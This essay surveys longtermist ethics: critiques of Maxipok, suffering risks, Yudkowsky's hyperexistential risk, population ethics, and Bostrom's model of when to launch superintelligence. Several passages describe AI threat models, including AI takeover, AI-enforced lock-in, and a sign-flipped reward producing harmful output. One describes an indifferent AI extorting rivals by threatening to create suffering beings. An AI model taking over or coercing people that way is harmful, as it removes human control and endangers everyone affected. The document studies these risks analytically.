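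If we set *K*₀ at 1 and ignore all other risks, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government therefore makes the future about 4% worse overall, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it because it lowers existential risk.

The result depends on the numbers. Creating a world government breaks even if the risk without one is 5%, and if that risk were 10%, creating one would be a gain of 0.05. The calculation also gives no extra weight to people alive today. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million deaths on average, and someone who gives priority to present people could reasonably accept some loss of diversity to prevent those deaths.

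### Are futures all or nothing?

Maxipok would still be good advice if almost every future were either excellent or nearly worthless. Making a good future slightly better would then achieve very little compared with avoiding a worthless one. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They define it as the claim that the future's value is very likely to fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can produce a future outside them. They consider three arguments for it.

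The first is that decent civilisations keep improving. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will end up achieving 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments in case they change his mind, so his society might never improve.

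The second is that value may have an upper limit, and common-sense utopia may already be close to it. If so, most futures in which humanity survives could be nearly as good as possible.

The third argument assumes that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any ordinary use. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best thing "valorium". If happiness is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most happiness from each unit of energy. Compared with a future full of valorium, any other future would be worth almost nothing.

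The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and the same may be true of pleasure. Most people also seem unwilling to give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about valorium, partly because future minds could be capable of much greater happiness than ours.

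They reply more generally that different groups may divide up the universe. If the people who want valorium control 30% of it, the future is worth about 0.3, which is in neither cluster. Giving them a slightly larger share would make the future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe. This reply is most convincing if there are only a few groups. With millions of groups, each following its own values, it could be very hard for anyone today to change the shares.

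MacAskill and Assadi add that we should be unsure whether Dichotomy is true, and that averaging across views that accept it and views that reject it generally gives a spread of values rather than two clusters. The averaged values could still form two clusters if far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, but they see no good reason to think so.

### Is common-sense utopia nearly the best?

The idea that value has an upper limit deserves more attention, because it matches how most people think. Hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If most people are right, common-sense utopia has a large share of the value of even the best possible future.

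MacAskill and Assadi object that the limit might apply to the value of the whole universe. If there are countless alien civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. A curve that flattens looks almost straight over a short enough stretch, so doubling our contribution would still roughly double its value. It also seems absurd that the happiness of distant aliens should affect how good it is for us to help each other. Applying the limit only to the difference humanity makes avoids both problems.

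They also argue that suffering has no such limit. Suppose a solar system will soon contain a huge number of beings in agony. A machine has a 10% chance of creating ten times as many of them and a 90% chance of ending everything painlessly. If ten times as many suffering beings is ten times as bad, using the machine is exactly as bad as leaving it alone. That seems at least roughly right. If suffering did have a limit, a world close to that limit could gain a trillion more victims without becoming noticeably worse.

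But suppose there is a low limit to how good happiness can make the future, and no limit to how bad suffering can make it. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If one happy star system is already close to the best possible future, and one star system full of agony is about equally bad, then filling them all with agony would be around 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of that outcome would make extinction better on average than survival. This is a serious problem for anyone who appeals to limited value to defend Maxipok, but it doesn't show that value is unlimited. Someone who finds the conclusion unbelievable could instead doubt that we should multiply such tiny probabilities by such huge amounts of suffering.

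The possibility of a limit can also make a big difference to *F*. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides their confidence equally between three moral views. One has no limit and gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001, while the other two have an upper limit and give it 0.8. The average is about 0.53. If Surviving always led to common-sense utopia, *F* would also be 0.53, and with *S* at 0.8 the Flourishing problem would be only 3.5 times as large as the Surviving problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this average assumes the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. On the methods of comparison they find most plausible, the difference is larger on the unlimited view, so that view should count for more.

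### Will early efforts last?

Maxipok might also be good advice because the effects of everything except a catastrophe eventually fade. Empires fall and religions change, so it would be surprising if a law passed this decade still mattered in a million years.

*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that AI could make human decisions last much longer. An AI system that enforces a constitution can keep exact copies of itself in many places and check them against the original, so its goals need not drift as the values of human officials do. Star systems are also so far apart that they may be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles them first may keep them. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Temporary events could also have permanent effects. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then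 use advanced AI to stay in power forever.

They add that if the effects of everything except extinction did fade over time, this would support preserving any civilisation that descends from ours, not Maxipok. That might include a civilisation run by the AI systems that had replaced us. Preventing an AI takeover would then no longer be a priority.

These are good reasons to think some decisions could last, but people also need to predict which ones will last and whether their effects will be good. People who write a constitution for digital minds can't know what those minds will be like. Preventing extinction has a more predictable effect, since survivors can still correct their mistakes if nothing has been locked in.

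### Is this still existential risk?

Many of the lock-ins that MacAskill worries about could count as existential catastrophes. Suppose that if humanity Survives, the future has a one in eleven chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise locked in at 0.01, so that *F* is 0.1. If *S* is 0.8, the chance of the future worth 1 is about 7%. Every other future permanently loses at least 99% of what was possible, so existential risk on Bostrom's definition is about 93%. Someone who followed Maxipok would want to reduce all of that risk, including the part that MacAskill classes under Flourishing.

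This objection gets stronger the more fragile good futures are. If a single moral mistake usually ruins nearly everything, as the multiplication of factors suggests, then most mistakes are existential catastrophes and the two sides should fund much the same work. They disagree in substance only about smaller permanent losses, such as the 5% in the world-government case or a slightly worse division of the stars. MacAskill's practical point holds either way, because people who say they work on existential risk have mostly worked on extinction and AI takeover.

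It is also unclear whether Bostrom ever held the view that MacAskill and Assadi attack. They define Maxipok precisely as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which one counterexample doesn't refute. "Look both ways before you cross the road" is good advice even though someone running from a fire should sometimes ignore it.

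A replacement for Maxipok would need to lead to better decisions in practice. MacAskill and Assadi suggest preventing bad lock-ins and improving any that do occur. They would prioritize "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. But their approach is harder to apply than Maxipok, because people first have to agree on which lock-ins are bad. Rival governments could agree not to cause human extinction while disagreeing about religion, democracy and the rights of digital minds.

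Some of their proposals need much less agreement. Governments could temporarily ban claims on resources in space, or write treaties on digital rights that expire unless countries renew them. They could also try to stop any single company or country from controlling the most powerful AI. A conservative, a socialist and a utilitarian could all support these measures, because each would lose more if one of the others made the decision permanently.

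## Preventing extreme suffering first

MacAskill's model mostly leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, which are the ones that writers with suffering-focused views worry about most.

### Where the idea of s-risks came from

In the early 2010s, the essayist Brian Tomasik wrote that settling space could multiply suffering. He helped found the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor developed the idea in the institute's 2016 essay on astronomical suffering, and credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risk", or s-risk. They objected that "existential risk" put extinction in the same category as futures full of suffering, and that many people used the term as if it meant only extinction.

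Max Daniel introduced s-risks to newcomers in a 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk talk. He borrowed Bostrom's method of sorting risks by how many individuals they affect and how badly, and put s-risks at the top of both scales. He treated them as the worst kind of existential risk but allowed that some might not be existential risks.

Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The victims would outnumber everyone alive today by more than a quadrillion to one, so the event is an s-risk. But there would still be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. If each victim's misery cancels out one happy life, the event destroys only a ten-billionth of the future's value. Humanity keeps nearly all of its potential, so the event is not an existential catastrophe.

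The proportions are the same as in a world slightly more crowded than ours where one person is miserable and everyone else is happy. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on keeping a single child in misery, and some citizens leave when they find out. Readers who would leave too may not think that 10³⁵ happy lives outweigh the suffering that comes with them.

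### By-products, cruelty and conflict

Suffering on this scale would probably require artificial sentience, meaning machines or programs that can feel. Daniel introduces the idea with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A digital copy of a woman refuses to run her owner's smart home, so a technician makes her experience months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Her suffering alone would not be an s-risk, but a company could create one by copying her billions of times.

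Much of the suffering could be a by-product of pursuing other goals. The first sentient programs might be unable to communicate, so their makers could hurt them without noticing. An AI might also run simulations full of sentient beings to learn something useful. Factory farming is a precedent, since farmers want to produce cheap meat and don't want to make animals suffer.

Extreme suffering could be inflicted deliberately, for example by a sadistic dictator with advanced technology. Daniel thinks such cases account for only a small part of the danger. Other researchers take them more seriously and have studied ways to keep people with sadistic or psychopathic traits out of power.

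Conflict can produce terrible suffering even if nobody wants it. Suppose one powerful AI cares about sentient beings and another doesn't. The indifferent AI could threaten to create billions of beings in agony unless its rival hands over resources. If the rival refuses, the indifferent AI may carry out the threat so that others believe its future threats.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, notes that all these routes involve the ability to create huge numbers of new beings. If the number of beings were fixed, their lives could still be horrible, but total suffering would be far more limited.

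Each scenario sounds far-fetched, but people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If ten independent routes each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 9.6%. But nobody knows that each chance is 1% rather than 0.001%, and adding more scenarios doesn't raise the total much if each is close to impossible. Daniel claims that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because both depend on much the same technology. That seems a fair challenge to people who already worry about AI, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks digital minds could never feel anything.

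### Why an almost-aligned AI could be worse than an indifferent one

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk that an AI causes an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone. He argues that developers should stay far away from any design that could cause such an outcome. His example is an AI that contains an exact copy of human values, a formula *V* that scores every possible future by how good it is. An AI that maximises *V* would look for the best future, while one that maximises −*V* would look for the worst. Because the two designs differ only by a minus sign, a cosmic ray that changed one bit of the computer's memory might turn one into the other. An AI designed only to maximise paperclips would be safer in this respect, because with the sign reversed it would try to get rid of paperclips. It might kill everyone, but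 it would have no particular reason to torture anyone.

Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to mark lowest. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when it was over.

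A copy of *V* would also be useful to a blackmailer, since the most effective threat is the outcome that *V* ranks lowest. One possible fix is to teach the AI that the worst thing in the universe is something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If the sign of *V* flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, and a blackmailer would threaten to print them. Yudkowsky thinks this fix would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would bother to print the code if the AI didn't hate it, and would remove the rule from the goals of any successor it built.

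He prefers an early AI that does limited tasks and contains no full description of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. If people help to train it by labelling outcomes, they could give "dead" and "worse than dead" the same label. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another copy of the essay, points out that such an AI would have no preference between killing people and something worse, and would never let a patient in agony die. Another reader doubts that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate. This doubt is stronger now that developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which describes torture as well as kindness.

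A broader worry is the near miss, where developers get human values almost right. Such an AI might want as much conscious life as possible but give no weight to pain. An indifferent AI would kill everyone, but it would have less reason to fill the universe with minds like ours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction caused by an indifferent AI is worth 0, the future under a fully aligned AI is worth 1, and the future after a near miss is worth −10. A research programme makes the indifferent AI 12 percentage points less likely, full alignment 10 points more likely, and the near miss 2 points more likely. The programme is then worse than no programme, because it changes the expected value of the future by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

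Nobody has a reliable estimate for any of these numbers. Yudkowsky himself thinks that few goals would lead an AI to cause outcomes worse than death, because most simple goals would lead it only to kill people. Better alignment might also prevent the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause as a by-product. The near-miss argument is therefore a good reason for developers to add safeguards against the worst failures, but a weak reason to stop working on alignment.

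### What putting suffering first depends on

Suffering is bad on every plausible moral view, so nobody needs unusual values to think that s-risks are worth preventing. Putting them ahead of everything else requires a further argument. In the Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel warns against concluding that we should prevent s-risks just because we should prevent the worst risks and s-risks are the worst. This reasoning leaves out how likely s-risks are, how much anyone can do about them, and how many people are already working on them. A classical utilitarian, who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering of the same size, could put s-risks first if they were neglected enough, and someone who cared only about suffering could ignore them if nothing would help.

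Suffering-focused writers often add the premise that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. If it takes *k* units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, a future with *H* expected units of happiness and *D* expected units of suffering is worth *H* − *kD*, which is positive only if *H*/*D* is greater than *k*. Someone who expects a thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering should therefore think the future is worth having if *k* is 100, but not if *k* is 10,000. So giving extra weight to suffering doesn't by itself make extinction better than survival. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists put the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. They think that estimate is far too high, but accept that the ratio is probably above one.

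A stronger premise is that no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering. Aaron Bergman defends it in his part of *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, by Pilz, Bergman and colleagues. Bergman thinks a perfectly rational being that cared only about its own pleasure and pain would refuse a week of the worst possible torture, no matter how much happiness it was offered in return. If he is right, 10³⁵ happy lives can't make up for one life that contains such torture.

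This premise avoids what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose ten billion people have wonderful lives worth 100 each, for a total of 10¹². We replace them with ten billion people whose lives are nothing but torment, at −100 each, and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.01 each. Once there are more than 2 × 10¹⁴ of these barely good lives, the total is higher than before. Counting suffering a thousand times as heavily only raises the number of barely good lives needed to about 10¹⁷. We need something like Bergman's premise to reject the trade however many of these lives we add.

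But that premise is hard to reconcile with how people judge small risks. Driving to the cinema involves a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash, and almost everyone thinks a good film is worth that risk. If the chance is one in a billion, then a billion trips will cause about one such death, and it is hard to say why each trip was worth the risk if all of them together were not. Someone who says that no trip is worth it would have to give up almost everything that involves leaving the house.

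Classical utilitarians can also explain the intuition without accepting the premise. The worst pains are probably more intense than the greatest pleasures, perhaps because a serious injury could end an animal's chances of reproducing, while one good meal would barely improve them. The torture example may therefore compare a large amount of suffering with a smaller amount of happiness. People are also bad at imagining a million years of joy. Anthony DiGiovanni, whose critique Pilz and colleagues recommend, replies that other biases favour happiness. Evolution would have weeded out creatures that didn't find life worth living, and many pleasures seem valuable partly because they relieve hunger, boredom or loneliness. These explanations don't settle much, because each side can explain away the other's intuitions.

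Knutsson relies on a different premise, that it is especially wrong to impose a risk of extreme suffering on some beings purely for the benefit of others. A driver may speed a little to get an injured stranger to hospital, although this puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but it would be wrong to take the same risk just to intensify someone's pleasure. Knutsson thinks that settling space to create happy lives is like the second case. If things go badly, the victims will not be the individuals who would have been happy had things gone well, so nobody takes the gamble for their own sake. This can count against settling space even if happiness would far exceed suffering.

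Applied strictly, Knutsson's premise would seem to imply that almost everyone who has ever had children acted wrongly, since any family line could include someone who suffers terribly. But he allows good enough reasons to override it. The premise is also a much weaker objection to preventing a deadly pandemic, because saving people who are already alive isn't a pure benefit in his sense.

### Is the future worth having on average?

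To judge whether survival is better than extinction, we need to know how much happiness and suffering to expect, as well as the exchange rate between them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) give the best-known argument that the expected balance favours survival, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. In the first parts of their argument, they assume that welfare adds up across beings and that creating happy lives is good.

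They first imagine a society like today's spreading through space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and wild animals may too. The model's result depends on how much small animals count. If each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, a human with 86 billion neurons counts 860,000 times as much as an insect with 100,000, and the future's total value is positive. If each counts instead in proportion to the square root of its number of neurons, the human counts only about 930 times as much, and the total is negative.

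Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about motives. Future people will probably want some things we value and some we don't care about, but they are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is terrible. As technology gives them more control over the world, they are therefore likely to create more good than bad.

DiGiovanni replies that suffering can occur without anyone valuing it. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce human-caused suffering would have failed to foresee factory farming. He adds that suffering may be easier to produce than value. Many people would see little worth in a universe of mindless pleasure, because they also want friendship, knowledge and freedom, but a universe of mindless pain would be terrible even if it contained nothing else. A future in which only some things go right could therefore contain much suffering but little value.

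Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that human extinction may not leave the universe empty. Aliens, a later species on Earth or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead, perhaps with less compassion. DiGiovanni turns this into a test for people who expect human settlement of space to be bad. If *p* is the chance that someone else settles space after humans die out, and *x* is how many times worse their settlement would be than ours, then human survival is the lesser evil only if *p* × *x* is greater than 1. If *p* is 10%, their settlement would have to be more than ten times worse than ours. Aliens might also arrive later and reach less of the universe, which would limit the harm.

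They also argue that humans might one day rescue suffering beings elsewhere. They assume that future people will put 40 times as much effort into good aims as into bad ones. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most we could justify, and the conclusion reverses at that ratio. Both ratios are guesses, so the argument isn't strong evidence for either side.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk range from neutral on some consequentialist views to extremely good on others. One reason they give is that such efforts often also promote peace and cooperation, which would help prevent s-risks.

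Pilz and colleagues wrote their reply for a criticism contest and had committed to the negative side before doing most of the research. They argue that it matters how humanity dies out, because a pandemic would leave wild animals behind with nobody to help them, while a disaster that destroyed all life would also end animal suffering. After making the strongest case they could, one member of the team still thought survival was probably good, because people are much more likely to build an AI that pursues what is valuable than one that pursues suffering.

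The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on the kind of catastrophe. According to *Which World Gets Saved*, preventing an asteroid strike saves an average world, because asteroids hit peaceful and violent societies alike. Preventing a nuclear war disproportionately saves worlds where people are prone to violence. If those worlds have terrible futures, a war that ended them early could prevent those futures. But many wars would leave survivors, who might build something even worse, so this is a poor reason to tolerate the risk.

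### Mogensen on whether these views favour extinction

Critics often say that suffering-focused views imply that extinction is desirable. The classic example is R. N. Smart's 1958 objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone who went on living would suffer at least a little, so the view implies it would be better if everyone died.

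Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that this argument leaves out animals. Killing every human would minimise human suffering but might not minimise suffering overall. Negative utilitarianism does seem to imply that it would be better if all sentient life ended, which is one reason few philosophers now accept the theory.

A more popular view is the procreation asymmetry, on which miserable new lives make the world worse and happy ones make it neither better nor worse. Such a view seems to make the distant future count only against survival, but Mogensen shows that this doesn't follow. His example gives each person a score for their whole life, with anything above 0 worth living:

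| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World B adds two lives worth living to World A, so according to the asymmetry it is not worse than A. World C is plausibly better than World B, since the same people exist in both and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. But then C can't be worse than A, even though it contains a miserable life that A doesn't. Adding good lives can apparently stop something bad from making an outcome worse, which is why the philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

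Greedy neutrality can cancel out good things too. Suppose Afryea's life improves from 5 to 6, and Beom-seok comes into existence with a life worth 1. This outcome is worse than a world where both have lives worth 5, which, on the asymmetry, is no better than a world where Afryea lives alone at 5. So Afryea's gain hasn't made the world better overall. Someone who accepts the asymmetry will therefore find it equally hard to show that extinction would be good or that it would be bad.

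Mogensen finds that views without a suffering focus can also have surprising results. On critical-level views, for example, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain threshold. Most wild animals probably make the world worse on these views, because their lives fall below any threshold high enough to avoid Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than a population of excellent ones. The damage that humans do to wildlife would then not be much of an argument for human extinction.

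He also discusses a version of total utilitarianism on which any amount of some higher good, such as understanding or artistic creation, outweighs any amount of simple pleasure or pain. On this view, the best human lives could outweigh any number of mildly bad ones, perhaps including the lives of factory-farmed chickens. This reverses Bergman's premise by positing a kind of good that no amount of lesser suffering can outweigh.

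### Why suffering-focused writers don't want to cause extinction

Someone could believe an empty universe would be better than the likely future and still oppose any attempt to bring it about. DiGiovanni opposes even non-violent efforts to raise the risk of extinction. He warns that they could end up "severely tarnishing the cause of compassionately reducing suffering". They could also fail and leave a damaged world with weaker international cooperation and crueller values, which would make s-risks more likely. He adds that we should be unsure which moral view is right, and that common sense weighs heavily against such extreme actions.

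Knutsson doesn't think the absence of future happy people would be a disaster, any more than a lifeless planet is. But he counts each death in an involuntary extinction as a disaster for the person who dies, and thinks we should treat such an extinction like any other mass death. On his view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and the painless extinction of everyone tonight would still be terrible, though not for the reason Parfit gave.

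Althaus and Gloor want people like themselves to cooperate with those who hope for a great future in space. They propose "taking care of the things that could go wrong" rather than opposing efforts to ensure survival. They also recommend thinking of moral uncertainty as a parliament, in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The members bargain, so those who hold a fifth of the seats can get their way on the issues they care about most. Preventing s-risks could be a good bargain for the other members too, if they have to give up only a small part of the future they want.

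Many measures already serve both those who prioritize preventing extinction and those who prioritize preventing extreme suffering. Knutsson suggests helping victims of wars of aggression recover and defend themselves, which relieves suffering now and may discourage future wars. Preventing wars between great powers and keeping cruel people out of government would reduce both risks.

Other measures help prevent either extinction or extreme suffering, but not both. Daniel imagines ensuring that a superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, but it would stop an AI that causes suffering from doing so for billions of years. Disaster shelters make survival more likely without improving the future that follows. Althaus and Gloor worry that people who had to rebuild civilisation from shelters might have worse values and more dangerous arms races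 than people today. Under their cooperative approach, someone with suffering-focused views might decline to pay for the shelters but wouldn't try to stop anyone else from building them.

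## People alive today and the timing of superintelligence

Someone who puts staying alive first might have reason to favour building superintelligence even if it could cause human extinction. Everyone now alive will die anyway unless somebody finds a way to stop ageing, and a superintelligence might find one. Forgoing it to avoid the risk of extinction could therefore mean near-certain death from old age.

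In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyzes the timing of superintelligence for people alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares building it to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation isn't safe either. He adopts a person-affecting view for the sake of the analysis and says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

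### When launching raises life expectancy

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Someone who kept that risk forever would live for about 1/0.0007 more years on average, or around 1,400. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

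(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%.

The general version adds the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now is then better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and equal quality, this gives 97% again. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence does little to slow ageing and people have 60 years left to live instead of 40, it falls to about 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing.

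A reader of the forum version pointed out that life expectancy is the same whether a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the second case monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, since it would probably end humanity. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows when launching raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are the same.

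### How long to wait for better safety

People could also launch superintelligence later, after more research has made it safer. If a launch today had a 50% chance of killing all 1,000 people in a group, an average of 500 would get the long life. In Bostrom's model, about 25 of the 1,000 die during a year of waiting. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the chance of failure next year is 45%, and an average of 975 × 0.55, or about 536, get the long life, so waiting is better. If safety work cuts the risk by only a hundredth each year, the number is about 492, so launching at once is better.

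Very fast progress in safety work also favours an early launch. If safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, the number is about 926 after one year and 946 after two, but it drops to 927 after three, because by then hardly any risk is left and people are still dying.

In general, if the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), people should launch once the remaining risk is down to

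(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

At 10% progress a year this is about 19%. With no progress *r* is 0, and the formula gives the 97% of the simple model. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best waiting times, of which these are a selection:

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
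| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These waits are probably too short. In the model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. It is lower because most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of those years, not evenly throughout them. Far fewer people would die during a brief delay than the model implies, although annual deaths would rise as today's population aged.

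### Impatience, better lives and caution

People often value benefits less the later they come. Economists model this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a good year of life counts for half as much if it is 23 years away. Discounting at this rate shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then drops from 97% to 44%. With a 50% initial risk and 10% safety progress a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

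Impatience can shorten the wait if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because every year of waiting postpones the better life. In the same case, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is equally good before and after the launch, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life afterward is twice as good.

But if safety is improving, no future is good enough to justify launching superintelligence regardless of the risk, because a better future also means more to lose if the launch goes wrong. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, people should wait until the risk is below about 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good.

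Most people would also refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this by giving each extra year less value the more years a person already has. In his main version, the value of a life is proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, so doubling that length makes the life only about 1.67 times as valuable. Half of 1.67 is less than 1, so the coin flip is a bad bet. With this adjustment, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the threshold for launching now rather than never is about 61%. The best wait in the example is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

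### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, but before they deploy it. Until they have that system, safety researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research, so the risk would fall quickly until the easy improvements run out.

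In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and safety work cuts that risk by 5% a year until the system arrives. Safety work then cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, before slowing again. The best pause after the system arrives is 1.3 years. If developers could also bring its arrival forward, the best plan would be to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years. Skipping the five years raises the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, but about 12% of people in the model would have died during that time.

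Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means developing the technology quickly, then being ready to pause before full deployment. This is the closest he comes to practical advice, and it depends on developers actually pausing. If competition prevented the five-year pause, they would launch at a 50% risk instead of 39%. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption, since no one has measured it.

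He also models safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. Developers then need a rule for when to launch based on the results, since no fixed date can be best for both a safe system and a dangerous one. Testing helps only if developers are willing to act on bad results. In one scenario, it adds about a year and a half to the average wait and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk.

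Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and hardware might keep improving, making progress more sudden when the pause ended. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban, or governments might enforce it with powers that led to totalitarian rule. He worries less about a leading company using up its head start on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up, although this also limits how much the pause can improve safety.

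### Old, sick and poor people

The best date to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. In a model with a constant death rate, someone who can expect five more years has about a 14% chance of living through a ten-year delay, compared with 85% for someone who can expect sixty. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose if the launch fails.

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people tend to gain most from it. But it is debatable whether an old person is worse off than a young one, since the old person has fewer years left but has already lived longer.

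Bostrom rejects giving people priority because they have lived fewer years so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just for being younger, since both would live to 30 without the treatment. If we compare whole lifespans instead, extra weight goes to whoever would otherwise have the shortest life. In rich countries this mostly favours older people, because the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

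If years beyond about seventy add little to the value of a life, the launch of superintelligence should come considerably later, because old people would gain little from centuries more and young people would risk losing the ordinary lifespan they could have had. Bostrom suspects that extra years look unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly still valued more life, but wanting another year in one's eighties is weak evidence about the value of another thousand years.

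### If failure is worse than death

In all these models, a failed launch kills everyone. Bostrom doesn't calculate what happens if it leads to something worse, but his figures make this easy to do. Suppose that people survive a failed launch and their lives are then so bad that the total is −*D*, measured in ordinary good years. Launching is better than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 − *x* × *D* > 40,

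or *x* < 1,360/(1,400 + *D*). A year with a quality of −1 is as bad as an ordinary year is good.

| What failure means for each person | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| Immediate death, as Bostrom assumes | 97% |
| 40 years at −1 | 94% |
| 1,400 years at −0.567, the lowest value in the new UK health survey | 62% |
| 1,400 years at −1 | 49% |
| 1,400 years at −10 | 9% |

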